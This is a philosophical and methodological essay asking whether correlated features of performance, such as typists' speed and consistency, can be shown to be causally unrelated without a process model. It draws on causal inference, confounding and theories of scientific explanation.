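# Can correlated features of performance be shown to be causally unrelated without a model of how the performance is produced?

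## What the question asks

Measurable features of performance tend to be correlated. People who solve one kind of puzzle quickly usually solve other kinds quickly, practised movements are mostly both fast and even, and AI systems that score high on one test usually score high on others. These correlations are well documented, but what they reveal about causes is much less clear. The question is whether two correlated features can be shown to have no causal bearing on each other without a model of how the performance is produced.

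Typing is a convenient example because a computer can time every keystroke. In *Expertise in Typewriting*, Gentner (1984) compared professional typists with high-school students in their first typing course. The professionals typed faster (61 to 112 words per minute, against 13 to 41 for the students), generally made far fewer errors, and were more consistent in their timing. To measure consistency, Gentner timed the interval between two keystrokes each time the same three-letter sequence came up. He then divided the spread of the middle half of those intervals by their median, so that slow typists would not look irregular just because they were slow. For pairs of different letters typed with the same finger, such as *de*, this ratio averaged 0.450 among the students and 0.154 among the professionals.

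The data fit three explanations of why the professionals are both fast and consistent. Speed might make them consistent, if a fast stroke leaves less room for hesitation. Consistency could also increase speed, since a typist who stops hesitating loses the long pauses that slow her down. Or practice could produce both. Gentner puts the typical professional's time at the keyboard at more than 10,000 hours.

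### Terms

*Performance properties* are measurable features of how someone does a task, such as speed, error rate and the spread of the intervals. A *descriptive generalisation* is a statement that certain properties regularly occur or vary together, such as "professionals are faster and steadier than students". It does not explain why they do.

A descriptive generalisation can be very robust and still cover a good deal of variation. According to *On the relation between the mean and the variance* (Wagenmakers, Grasman and Molenaar, 2005), almost every psychological study finds that response times vary more where they are longer on average. *On the Relation of Mean Reaction Time and Intraindividual Reaction Time Variability* (2009) reports on 101 younger and 103 older adults who did a memory task in over 100 daily sessions. The link between average speed and variability differed reliably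 from person to person and between the age groups.

Speed is *causally relevant* to consistency if some change to speed alone would change how consistent the typist is, or how likely she is to be consistent. One such change is enough to establish relevance, whereas to deny relevance is to claim that no change anyone could make to speed alone would have either effect.

An *intervention* on a factor is a change made from outside that affects the outcome only through that factor. Suppose an experimenter raises the typist's speed by asking for one keystroke per metronome beat. This is a poor intervention on speed because the regular beat may also steady her strokes, whatever the pace. A bonus for finishing early would be better, provided it did not also change how carefully she types.

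A *process model* is a description of the steps, parts or quantities that produce a performance, from which the measured properties can be derived. The psychologists David Rumelhart and Donald Norman built one for typing in 1982. In their simulation, as Gentner describes it, several letters of a word compete to be typed at once. Each letter inhibits all the letters after it, so the first is normally the most active and is typed first. When Rumelhart lowered the inhibition, the average interval became shorter, and the pattern of fast and slow letter pairs changed from one like the students' to one like the professionals'. In the model, overall speed and the pattern both follow from the strength of the inhibition, so there is no need to ask whether speed causes the pattern. The result concerned average intervals, not how much an interval varies between repetitions, so it does not settle the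 question about consistency.

### What "causally unrelated" can mean

Someone who calls speed and consistency causally unrelated may have any of four claims in mind:

- Speed does not affect consistency.
- Neither affects the other.
- They share no cause.
- They come from separate processes.

The weakest claim is that one feature does not affect the other, which can be true even if the second affects the first. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, analysed an online typing test that 168,960 volunteers completed. Speed correlated at −0.36 with the share of keypresses used to delete text, on a scale where −1 and 1 are perfect correlations and 0 is none. Part of this correlation comes from how speed is measured. Words per minute is the length of the finished text divided by the time it took, so correcting errors lowers measured speed, but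 the correlation does not show whether speed affects errors.

Two properties can also share a cause without affecting each other. Suppose practice teaches a beginning typist to read ahead, which makes her faster, and settles each finger into one fixed path to each key, which makes her steadier. Suppose also that neither gain affects the other, so that speeding her up would not change the spread of the intervals between her keystrokes, and steadying her strokes would not change her pace. In a class of typists, the fast ones would still tend to be the steady ones, because they are the ones who have practised. Practice is here a *common cause*, a third factor that affects both properties and so makes them vary together. A researcher who calls the two properties "unrelated" is right if the word means only that neither affects the other, but wrong if it also means that they have no common cause.

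The claim that two features of performance share no cause should cover only causes that differ among the cases being compared. Otherwise it would be false even of speed and consistency in typing, since every typist needs oxygen for both. Even with this restriction, the claim is normally stronger than the claim that neither feature affects the other. If speed affected consistency, whatever made a typist fast would ordinarily affect her consistency too, through her speed.

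The claim that two features come from separate processes does not correspond exactly to any of the other three claims. Practice can train two separate processes, so separate processes can still have a common cause. A single process can also have two independent settings. A sewing machine, for example, has one dial for stitch length and another for thread tension, and neither dial moves the other. The claim about processes is hard even to state without at least a rough account of what the processes are. The other three claims do not seem to require such an account, so whether they can be shown without one is a real question.

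### Correlated over what?

A correlation holds over a particular set of cases. In the data of Dhakal and colleagues the cases are people, and faster people left fewer errors uncorrected (a correlation of −0.21). Pinet, Zielinski and colleagues (2022), in *Typing expertise in a large student population*, sorted French university students by speed and accuracy together and left out the middle third, so the two were bound to go together in the resulting groups. This makes the group figures weaker evidence of a link between speed and accuracy than they appear: 80 words per minute and 88% accuracy in the most proficient group, and 54 and 79% in the least proficient.

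The cases can also be tasks, and then the relation between speed and consistency may reverse. Among Gentner's professionals, letter pairs typed with one finger were the slowest and pairs typed with both hands were the fastest. The ratio of spread to median was 0.154 for the slow pairs and 0.324 for the fast ones. So the faster letter pairs were typed less consistently, even though the faster typists were more consistent. Some of this may be arithmetic, because dividing by a shorter median gives a larger ratio, but the sign of the relation does depend on whether one compares people or tasks.

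Finally, the cases can be occasions in the life of one person. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use typing to make the point. Forcing people to type faster leads to more errors, and yet people who type faster typically make fewer, because better typists are both quicker and more accurate. Invented figures for three typists, each over three sessions, show how both can hold at once:

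| | Slow session | Usual session | Fast session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typist A | 38 wpm, 89% correct | 40 wpm, 88% | 42 wpm, 87% |
| Typist B | 58 wpm, 92% correct | 60 wpm, 91% | 62 wpm, 90% |
| Typist C | 78 wpm, 95% correct | 80 wpm, 94% | 82 wpm, 93% |

Each typist loses one point of accuracy for every two words per minute she gains, so the correlation within each typist is −1. Across the three typists' averages it is +1, and pooling all nine sessions gives 0.91. If each typist's pace varied by eight words per minute either way instead of two, with the same trade-off between speed and accuracy, the pooled correlation would fall to 0.26, although the relations within each typist and between their averages would stay the same. A survey that tests everybody once has this problem because it tests some people on a fast day and others on a slow one. Its correlation mixes the within-person and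 between-person relations, as MATILDA's *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation*, a methods guide from Utrecht University, explains.

Someone who interpreted the upward trend across the averages as an effect of speed would advise Typist A to hurry. If the downward trend in her own sessions reflects what hurrying does, following that advice would make her worse. But a correlation within one person is still only a correlation, and her fast days might be the days when she does not care.

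*The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom and colleagues, 2009) gives the general argument for why findings about differences between people need not describe the processes in any one of them. If genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in height in a population, it does not follow that 80% of one woman's height comes from her genes, because the percentage describes variation among people, and there is no such variation within one person. The same applies to correlations across people. The paper notes that taller people may walk faster even if surgery to lengthen a person's legs would not make that person faster. Coffee could also make every drinker more neurotic even if heavier drinkers were, on average, less neurotic than lighter ones.

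They also describe a 1997 simulation by Peter Molenaar and two co-authors, which shows that the gap is wider than these examples suggest. The simulated people's scores over time followed different structures, with one to four underlying factors. A single-factor model still fitted the differences between these people well. Its good fit to the population therefore left open how nearly all of its members produced their scores.

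The two levels match completely only if everyone follows the same laws and nobody's typical performance changes over time, a condition statisticians call ergodicity. Borsboom and colleagues point out that if intelligence test scores met this condition and 20% of people scored above 115, each person would have to score above 115 on 20% of occasions, which is absurd.

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) report on 101 young adults who each worked on nine mental tasks in about 100 sessions over roughly six months. They computed the correlations among the tasks across people, and then separately for each person across days. All 101 personal patterns differed from the between-person pattern by more than chance would produce, and they also differed from one another. The researchers then tried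 to predict a participant's performance on one task from their performance on the other eight that day. After slow trends such as practice gains were removed, equations from the between-person data did no better, for almost all the tasks, than guessing the participant's own average.

Comparisons between people can still help us learn about causes. Borsboom and Haslbeck mention smoking and cancer, where the evidence for a process inside individual bodies came largely from differences between people. But a relation found between people does not automatically hold within each person, or the reverse. Anyone claiming that two performance properties are related, or unrelated, therefore has to specify which cases the claim covers.

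### Two opposed answers

One answer is that careful experiment is enough. *Accounting for Within- AND Between-Subject Effects* (Ben-Shachar, 2019) works through an example with five typists and names controlled experiments as the situation in which researchers need not worry that group and individual results diverge. To test whether speed affects consistency, researchers could randomly assign typists to hurry or keep their usual pace, then measure the spread of their typing intervals. If hurrying makes no difference to the spread at any pace they can manage, then speed does not affect consistency, and the experiment has shown this without a model of how the brain produces typing.

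The opposing answer is that only a theory of the process can establish whether the features are causally related. Randomised experiments yield averages, and Borsboom and Haslbeck observe that an average effect holds for each individual only if the effect is the same for everyone. Hurrying might steady half the typists and unsettle the rest by the same amount, and the average effect would be zero. Borsboom and Haslbeck argue that researchers need formal theories, exact enough to simulate, to work out which patterns to expect within people and which between them. They do not go as far as the opposing answer, since they accept that average effects and correlations can rule out some theories.

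Gentner's videotapes of typists' fingers reveal a further difficulty for the experimenter. Among eight students, the time between typing *d* and *e* depended mostly on how fast the finger moved (a correlation of −0.92). Among eleven professionals, that time had almost no correlation with finger speed (0.06) and depended instead on how soon the finger started moving (0.74). An instruction to type faster may therefore change one thing in a beginner and another in an expert. The two answers differ on whether an experimenter can know that she has changed only speed before she has an account of what a typist's speed consists of.

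## What correlations can show by themselves

Often nobody has intervened on a performer's speed or consistency, and the only evidence is a set of correlations. The best-known rule for drawing causal conclusions from such evidence is the *common cause principle*, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach presented in *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to the principle, if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Reichenbach also required the common cause to *screen off* the correlation, meaning that the two things are uncorrelated among cases in which that cause is the same.

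Reichenbach's own example was a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) supplies numbers for it. The food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor then has an 80% chance of falling ill. On other nights the chance is 10%. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and if their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17). Both are actually ill on 7.3%. But on nights with tainted food, both are ill 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so knowing that one actor is ill does not change the probability that the other is. The same is true on nights with good food, so the state of the food screens off one illness from the other.

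If practice were the only thing connecting speed with consistency in typing, fast typists would be no more consistent than slow typists with exactly the same practice. If age also affected both, the correlation would disappear only among typists of the same age and the same practice.

### Correlations without a causal connection

The principle has exceptions, and three of them turn up regularly in studies of performance. One involves quantities that change steadily over time. Sober (2001), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, argued that any two causally independent quantities that both keep rising will be correlated. His example was the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain, with these illustrative figures:

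| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The two rows correlate at 0.99. Both quantities are above their averages in the last four years and below them in the first four. Both are therefore high in half of the years, whereas if they were independent, we would expect both to be high in only a quarter. Yet nobody believes that the sea level affects bread prices, or that something else drives both.

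One reply, from the economist Kevin Hoover, is that this is not a correlation in the sense the principle requires. A frequency in a sample is a good estimate of a probability if the cases are like separate draws from the same urn, but successive years are not separate in this way, because a high sea level this year makes a high one next year almost certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the principle points out that illnesses also last more than a day, so the same reasoning would rule out the theatre company example and many of the others that made the principle attractive.

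Daniel Steel accepts the correlation as genuine. If sea levels and bread prices vary independently within an early period and again within a late one, pooling the two periods will still produce a correlation, since both quantities are low in the first and high in the second. San Pedro agrees in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, a later paper that borrows Sober's title, and adds that whether a year falls in the first or second half of the series screens off the correlation. But a year's place in the series is hardly a cause. San Pedro concludes that such a correlation results from how the data were modelled and may need no causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain away the example and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences, and reformulates the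 principle as a fallible rule of evidence.

Sober thinks the sound part of the principle is a point about likelihood, that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. That seems the right way to use the principle here. The actors' joint illnesses favour tainted food because separate causes would rarely coincide so often. A correlation between two rising series doesn't favour a common cause, since separate causes would produce the same correlation.

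A twelve-year-old's typing speed and shoe size will both rise over a school year, so the exception matters for anyone who follows learners over time. Researchers often guard against this by correlating the changes between occasions instead of the levels. In Sober's figures the correlation between yearly changes is 0.47, and all of it comes from the fifth year, the only one in which the sea rose by more than one unit. Economists have worked on the problem for decades. Castle and Hendry, in *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, recount how Granger came upon cointegration, a way of linking series that drift over time, while trying to refute a criticism of his research on "nonsense regressions".

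Correlations can also come from the way cases got into the sample. Suppose 100 people apply to a typing agency, and speed and accuracy are unrelated among them:

| | Accurate | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25 | 25 |
| Slow | 25 | 25 |

The agency hires everyone who is fast or accurate and turns away only the 25 who are slow and careless. Of the 50 fast typists it hires, half are accurate. All 25 of the slow ones are accurate, since they would not have been hired otherwise. The correlation between speed and accuracy among the staff is −0.5, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause, because both affect who is hired. A researcher who kept only the fast and accurate typists and the slow and careless ones would get a correlation of 1 from the same applicants. Pinet and colleagues made a milder selection when they left out the middle third of their students. Correlations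 produced by selection are usually called Berkson's paradox, but *As Time Goes By*, a paper on Reichenbach's theory of time, credits the geneticist Sewall Wright, who described the effect in 1918.

The remaining exception is overlap between the measures. Someone who types *Lewis* has also typed *Lew*, but typing the first three letters is part of typing the word, not a cause of it. Suppose also that a school gives one mark for speed plus accuracy and another for accuracy plus layout. If speed, accuracy and layout are unrelated and vary equally, the two marks will still correlate at 0.5, because accuracy accounts for half the variation in each. Gentner's ratio of spread to median overlaps with speed too. It can be hard to tell whether two measures are distinct enough for the principle to apply, and philosophers have no agreed definition of distinctness.

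A researcher can check for all three exceptions without knowing how anyone types. She needs to know when the measurements took place, how people came to be in the sample and how the scores were calculated.

### Chain, fork and collider

Suppose the correlation between speed and consistency is not of these kinds, and that a researcher also measures how far ahead each typist reads. Reading ahead correlates 0.8 with speed and 0.7 with consistency, and speed and consistency correlate 0.56 with each other. Among typists who read equally far ahead, speed and consistency are uncorrelated. Three explanations fit these findings.

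In a *chain*, one factor affects a second, which affects a third. Fast typists might have time to read further ahead, and reading ahead might steady their strokes. The chain could also run the other way, if steady typists have attention to spare for reading ahead and this makes them faster. In a *fork*, the middle factor is a common cause of the other two, for example if reading ahead makes typists both faster and steadier. A fourth arrangement, the *collider*, produces a different pattern of correlations. In a collider, two factors both affect a third, as speed and accuracy both affected who got hired.

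| Structure | Speed and consistency in the whole sample | Among typists who read equally far ahead | Does speed affect consistency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed → reading ahead → consistency | Correlated | Uncorrelated | Yes |
| Speed ← reading ahead ← consistency | Correlated | Uncorrelated | No |
| Speed ← reading ahead → consistency | Correlated | Uncorrelated | No |
| Speed → reading ahead ← consistency | Uncorrelated | Correlated | No |

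Speed is causally relevant to consistency in the first row, and neither affects the other in the third, yet the predicted correlations are the same in both rows, so testing more typists would not tell them apart. If the relations are linear, even the sizes match, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 in both cases. Structures that imply the same independences are called *Markov equivalent*, and in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains, observational data identify only a class of such structures. Colliders are more useful for inferring the direction of causation than forks, which Reichenbach hoped to use, because only the collider's pattern differs from the other three.

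Even the collider pattern is less informative if there may be unmeasured causes. If one hidden factor affected speed and reading ahead, and another affected reading ahead and consistency, the data would match the last row. The researcher could still infer that reading ahead caused neither of the other two.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that probabilities determine a single causal structure if the order of the variables in time is known, nothing that affects two of them has been left out, and some fairly weak further assumptions hold. But a typist's speed and consistency are usually calculated from the same keystrokes, so neither precedes the other.

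### The two assumptions

Inferences like those in the table depend on assumptions about how causes and probabilities are related. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), gave the best-known account of how to discover causal structure from data, and their methods rely on two:

- The *causal Markov condition*: among cases alike in a variable's direct causes, that variable is independent of all the others except its own effects.
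- *Faithfulness*: the variables have no independences beyond those that the Markov condition implies.

The first assumption, the Markov condition, allows a researcher to infer a causal connection from a correlation. If speed and consistency had no causal connection, the condition would make them independent, so a correlation between them is evidence of a connection. Faithfulness allows the researcher to infer the absence of a connection from the absence of a correlation. It justifies the conclusion that, among the structures in the table, speed has no effect on consistency except through reading ahead.

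The Markov condition applies only if the list of variables includes every common cause of any two of them. Its defenders point out that randomised trials depend on it. When a coin toss determines who gets a drug, nothing about the patients affects who gets it, and doctors take a correlation between drug and recovery to mean that the drug worked. They would not be justified in doing so if things without a causal connection could be correlated.

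The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a counterexample to the condition. A factory's process produces a useful chemical on 80% of runs, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant on the same runs. The two therefore occur together on 80% of runs, but would do so on only 64% if they were independent. Starting the process is their common cause, but it does not screen them off from each other. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. His reply is good if the condition is meant as a generalisation about the actual world, which is all a student of typing needs. Outside quantum physics the condition seems fairly safe, provided the variables are distinct and the researcher has measured them finely enough.

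Faithfulness is more doubtful. It fails if one factor influences another by two routes that exactly cancel. A careful typist, for example, might slow down on difficult passages by just enough to keep her error rate constant. Difficulty would then affect her errors both directly and through her pace, but difficulty and errors would be uncorrelated. The same kind of cancellation can hide an effect in an experiment. Spirtes and colleagues defend the assumption with a theorem that such cases have "measure zero". Roughly, this means that if the strengths of the effects were drawn at random, an exact cancellation would have probability zero. But people who monitor their own errors adjust their pace to keep something constant rather than setting it at random, so exact cancellations, or near-cancellations that a sample of ordinary size could not distinguish from them, may be quite common in skilled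 performance.

Correlations can also fail to reveal a connection that involves rates of change. The forum post *Causality does not imply correlation* presents a series of paired measurements as a counterexample to the assumption that causally related variables are correlated. When a car makes a journey that starts and ends at rest, the net force on it determines how its speed changes, yet the correlation between force and speed at the same moment is zero over the whole journey. This is because the car passes through each speed as often while speeding up as while slowing down. Comparing the force with the speed a few seconds later would usually reveal the link.

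Cartwright objects more generally that causal conclusions require causal premises, or, as she puts it, "no causes in, no causes out". Suppose that smokers mostly live in the country and that city air is a stronger cause of lung cancer than smoking. Smokers might then get less lung cancer than non-smokers, and a researcher would have to compare people who live in the same kind of place to see the harm. But if she also compared only people with equal tar in their lungs, smoking would look harmless, because it does its damage through tar. To decide what to hold fixed, she must already know something about what causes what. In a study of typists, practice might need to be held fixed, like place of residence, while reading ahead might need to be left free to vary, like tar.

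Scientists routinely derive causal conclusions from probabilities, and Papineau (2025) asks what causation must be like for this to work. His position is compatible with Cartwright's because the Markov condition and faithfulness are causal premises. Cartwright's objection doesn't show that the premises must include a process model. For example, "Nothing affects both speed and consistency except practice" is a strong causal premise, but it leaves open how practice makes anyone faster.

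### When the common cause is badly measured

Researchers often try to rule out a common cause by *controlling* for it, that is, by estimating what the correlation would be among people who are alike in that respect. This works only as well as they can measure the cause.

Suppose practice correlates 0.8 with speed and 0.7 with consistency, and nothing else connects the two. If the relations are linear, speed and consistency will correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The correlation that remains after controlling for a third variable, called the partial correlation, is

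(r<sub>XY</sub> − r<sub>XP</sub> × r<sub>YP</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>XP</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>YP</sub>²)],

where X is speed, Y is consistency and P is the variable controlled for. With practice itself as P, the numerator is 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7, so the partial correlation is 0, as it should be.

Nobody can measure practice perfectly, however. Suppose the researcher asks typists how many hours they have spent at a keyboard, and their answers correlate 0.9 with the true amount, with errors unrelated to anything else. The answers will then correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with speed and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with consistency. The numerator becomes 0.56 − 0.4536 = 0.1064, the denominator is about 0.539, and a correlation of about 0.20 remains. Worse proxies leave more:

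| Correlation of the proxy with true practice | Correlation left between speed and consistency |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 |

A questionnaire that correlated 0.9 with what it is meant to measure would be very good, yet in a sample of 200 typists the leftover correlation of 0.20 would usually be statistically significant. A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident of it. Sorting people into broad groups leaves the same problem, because professionals differ greatly in how much they have practised, and more practice can make them both faster and steadier. A correlation that survives controls is therefore weak evidence that one feature affects the other, unless there is good reason to think the controls measure the common causes almost perfectly.

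A poor proxy can also hide a real link. If speed made typists less steady, the partial correlation between speed and steadiness might be −0.25 among typists with the same true practice. Controlling for the questionnaire answers would then bring the correlation between speed and steadiness to 0.

### Establishing relevance and establishing irrelevance

A correlation that doesn't come from trends, selection or overlap is good evidence of some causal connection, but the connection may be only a shared cause. It is harder to show that speed itself is relevant to consistency, though in favourable cases correlations can do so. Suppose that childhood piano lessons and typing courses are unrelated among students, and that students who had either type faster and more consistently. Suppose also that among equally fast typists, neither the lessons nor the courses make any difference to consistency.

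Consistency therefore can't make these students fast unless speed also affects consistency. If the effect ran only from consistency to speed, and the lessons affected only speed, pianists would be faster but no steadier than anyone else. A hidden common cause, such as general dexterity, would also be detectable. Among equally fast typists, those without piano lessons must have got their speed from something else, so on average they would have more of this dexterity and be steadier. Since they aren't, the remaining explanation, given the Markov condition and faithfulness, is that speed affects consistency. This argument requires no account of how the fingers move, but speed must be measured accurately, because errors would leave pianists steadier than other typists of the same measured speed.

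Irrelevance is harder to establish for features that are known to be correlated. The principle rules out irrelevance in the strong sense, which also excludes a shared cause, unless the correlation comes from one of the exceptions. A researcher who knew the agency's hiring rule and had the figures for all 100 applicants could show that speed and accuracy were unrelated in this sense. Failing to find a common cause would not be enough to show it. San Pedro discusses a theorem that for any finite set of correlations one can add hidden events that meet Reichenbach's conditions, although these events may not correspond to anything real.

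Correlations alone are more likely to establish the weaker claim, that neither feature affects the other. The researcher needs a factor that was settled before either feature developed, such as the method people first used to learn to type. Because the method came first, speed cannot affect consistency through it. If speed and consistency were uncorrelated among people who learned by the same method, then, given the two assumptions, the method would be a common cause and neither feature would affect the other.

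But this conclusion depends on a correlation being exactly zero, which no sample can show. If 100 typists gave a partial correlation of 0, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about -0.2 to 0.2. The researcher would also have to rule out effects that cancel each other, which she should expect most in people who adjust how they type to keep their results steady.

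## Describing performance and explaining it

Larger samples would narrow those confidence intervals, but even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that one feature causes the other. Suppose psychologists found an exceptionless law that everyone who types faster than 80 words per minute also types evenly. They could then predict that a typist who manages 90 will have even strokes, but her speed might play no part in making them even.

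### Explanation as derivation from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) gave the most influential account of scientific explanation in the last century. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, they argued that to explain an event is to derive a description of it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. Their first example is a thermometer in hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass does. The laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer imply that the column will fall and then rise.

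Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must be true, be testable and include a law that the derivation needs. Explanation and prediction have the same form, and differ only in whether anyone already knows that the event has happened. On this view the typing law explains the typist's evenness, since it implies that anyone who types at 90 words per minute will type evenly. They thought that psychologists explain behaviour in the same way, with laws of learning and conditioning that are less precise than those of physics.

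Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, collected arguments that meet these conditions but explain nothing. In the best known, John Jones avoided becoming pregnant last year because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and no man who regularly takes them becomes pregnant. In another, which Salmon credits to Henry Kyburg, some table salt dissolved in water because someone had cast a spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves in water.

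A defender of Hempel might deny that the generalisation about men and pills is a law. Hempel did separate laws from accidental truths, such as that every member of a certain school board is bald, but the generalisation about pills isn't accidental in that way, because it would hold of any man who took them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that anyone who denies that it is a law needs a principled reason, and philosophers have not agreed on an account of laws that would supply one.

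So a generalisation can be true and predict perfectly, yet mention a factor that makes no difference to the outcome. The typing law may be like this. If long practice always makes typists type evenly, and nobody reaches 80 words per minute without long practice, the law will hold whether or not speed contributes to evenness.

Salmon proposed to exclude such cases by comparing probabilities. Within a group, a factor is statistically irrelevant to an outcome if the outcome is equally probable among members with the factor and in the group as a whole. A man's probability of becoming pregnant is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant among men, though highly relevant among women. A claim of irrelevance must therefore specify the group, as must a claim of correlation.

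This test deals with the pills, but it can't be applied directly to correlated features. If speed and consistency are correlated, knowing a typist's speed changes the probability that she is consistent. A falling barometer also makes a storm more probable, although, as Siegel and Craver (2023) note in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, the storm would come even if someone had smashed every barometer. Salmon could reply that the barometer makes no difference to the probability once air pressure is held fixed. But then his test has the same limits as other inferences from correlations. For example, it can't tell a chain from a fork. He later gave up the purely statistical account for one based on physical processes that transmit causal influence.

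### Why psychological laws need explaining

The philosopher Robert Cummins drew a more radical conclusion. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argued that psychological laws do not explain anything in Hempel's sense, and that they are themselves what psychologists should be explaining. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A law states what regularly happens.
2. Stating what regularly happens does not explain why it happens, even if the statement yields accurate predictions.
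3. The laws of psychology hold only of systems with a particular make-up and organisation.
4. So psychologists should explain these laws by the make-up and organisation of the systems that obey them.

Cummins notes that psychologists call most of their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, people hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to be forming. Nobody would cite the effect to explain why a listener heard that consonant, because the effect is just the fact that listeners hear it.

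To support the second premise, he gives cases of prediction without explanation, and one of the reverse. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries, and Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. In the seventeenth century, anyone could predict that pounding a nail would heat it, and could measure by how much, although the leading theory of heat gave no reason why it should. Conversely, physicists understand why a falling leaf swirls but have no hope of predicting its path.

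The third premise distinguishes psychology from basic physics. Everything obeys the laws of motion, so no special structure explains why a particular thing obeys them. Livers do things that nothing else does, and a physiologist with a list of those effects would still want to know how a liver works.

Cummins thinks that the main things for psychology to explain are *capacities*, such as the ability to see depth or learn a language. Many effects are by-products of the way a system exercises a capacity. He compares two multiplying machines. One uses the method that children learn at school and works through the multiplier digit by digit. The other adds a number to itself again and again. If each digit or each addition takes one second, the times are:

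| Problem | School method | Repeated addition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × N | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 24 × N | 2 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 120 × N | 3 seconds | 120 seconds |

The answers are the same whichever method a machine uses, but the times differ, so the times can be used to tell which method it is. More generally, two models may account equally well for a capacity and still predict different by-products. Cummins therefore treats effects as important evidence, even when they are of little interest in themselves.

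He then imagines a third machine that finds the product by some quicker method, calculates how long repeated addition would have taken, and delays its answer to match. Suppose an experimenter makes this machine and the adding machine output whatever they have after ten seconds' work on 24 × N. The adding machine has completed only ten of its 24 additions, so its answer is wrong. The third machine, if it uses the school method, has had the product ready for eight seconds. Time is causally relevant to the adding machine's accuracy but, at this deadline, makes no difference to the third machine's, although their times and answers had matched on every earlier problem. Someone with the right model of each machine could have predicted this, but someone who had never looked inside either could also have discovered it by imposing the deadline.

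### Isolated contrasts and whole tasks

Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, doubted that such discoveries would accumulate into a coherent account. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) commented on a set of experimental papers that he admired. He listed 59 psychological phenomena and 24 either-or questions that drove research on them, such as whether the mind processes items one at a time or in parallel. Each new phenomenon prompted many experiments, but the questions never seemed to be settled. For example, when people hear different items in each ear, they find it easier to report everything from one ear before the other than to alternate. Researchers had written hundreds of papers trying to explain why, and Newell was confident that the latest would not settle the question.

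He thought the problem was that people can do the same task by different methods. To predict what someone will do, a psychologist must know the person's method, which depends on their goals, the structure of the task and the fixed features of their mental processing. This is a difficulty for experiments on typing, because one typist might respond to being told to hurry by reading further ahead, while another might stop checking her work.

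Newell also discussed William Chase and Herbert Simon's research on chess. They had found a perceptual ability that was greater in masters than in weaker players, and had a theory of how it could arise. He objected that this correlation did not yet explain why masters play better. Perhaps each pattern a master recognises brings a suitable move to mind, but to test this, somebody would have to write a program that worked that way and see how well it played. More generally, he wanted psychologists to build detailed models of how people carry out whole tasks, so that they could connect separate findings and test the models against human performance.

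Newell's complaint is about how findings accumulate, and it would not overturn a sound experiment that tests a single dependence. The ten-second deadline shows that the adding machine's accuracy depends on time, even if nobody ever works out how the machine multiplies. Newell's point about methods is a more serious problem for a finding of no effect, because opposite effects on typists who use different methods could cancel out in the average.

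### What makes something a process model

In *A framework for building cognitive process models*, Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020) adopt the term "process model", which Gregg and Simon had used for models with precise assumptions about how the mental processing of information leads to behaviour. By that standard, "practice makes typists faster and steadier" is not a process model, even when supported by exact correlations, because it leaves out everything between the practice and the keystrokes. Rumelhart and Norman's typing simulation is a process model because the intervals between keystrokes follow from how its letters inhibit one another.

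In *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, Hommel (2019) argues that a mechanistic theory must describe a system's components, the operations on them and how they are organised. An explanation of how a car moves, for example, must include the engine, transmission and wheels, roughly what each does and how they work together. The same explanation would fit petrol and electric cars. The components of a psychological theory can likewise be representations rather than parts of the brain, provided the theory specifies what happens to them. The letters in the typing model are an example of such representations.

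Some philosophers would not require components at all. Cummins points out that a cook's ability to bake a cake breaks down into simpler abilities, such as measuring and stirring, which belong to the whole cook and not to parts of her. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that analyses like this can meet the same standards as mechanistic explanations. Cummins also requires the analysis to eventually reach abilities that one can trace to the system's structure. Otherwise there is no reason to think it describes how this system does the task rather than one way the task could be done.

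Hommel complains that few psychological theories satisfy his criteria and that many only rename what they are supposed to explain. Researchers say that some objects attract more attention because they are more "salient", but salience is the power to attract attention. Researchers who study thinking often sort answers into rational and irrational, then propose two mental systems whose only function is to produce the two kinds of answer. Such labels can make correlated features look like products of one mechanism when nobody has described the mechanism.

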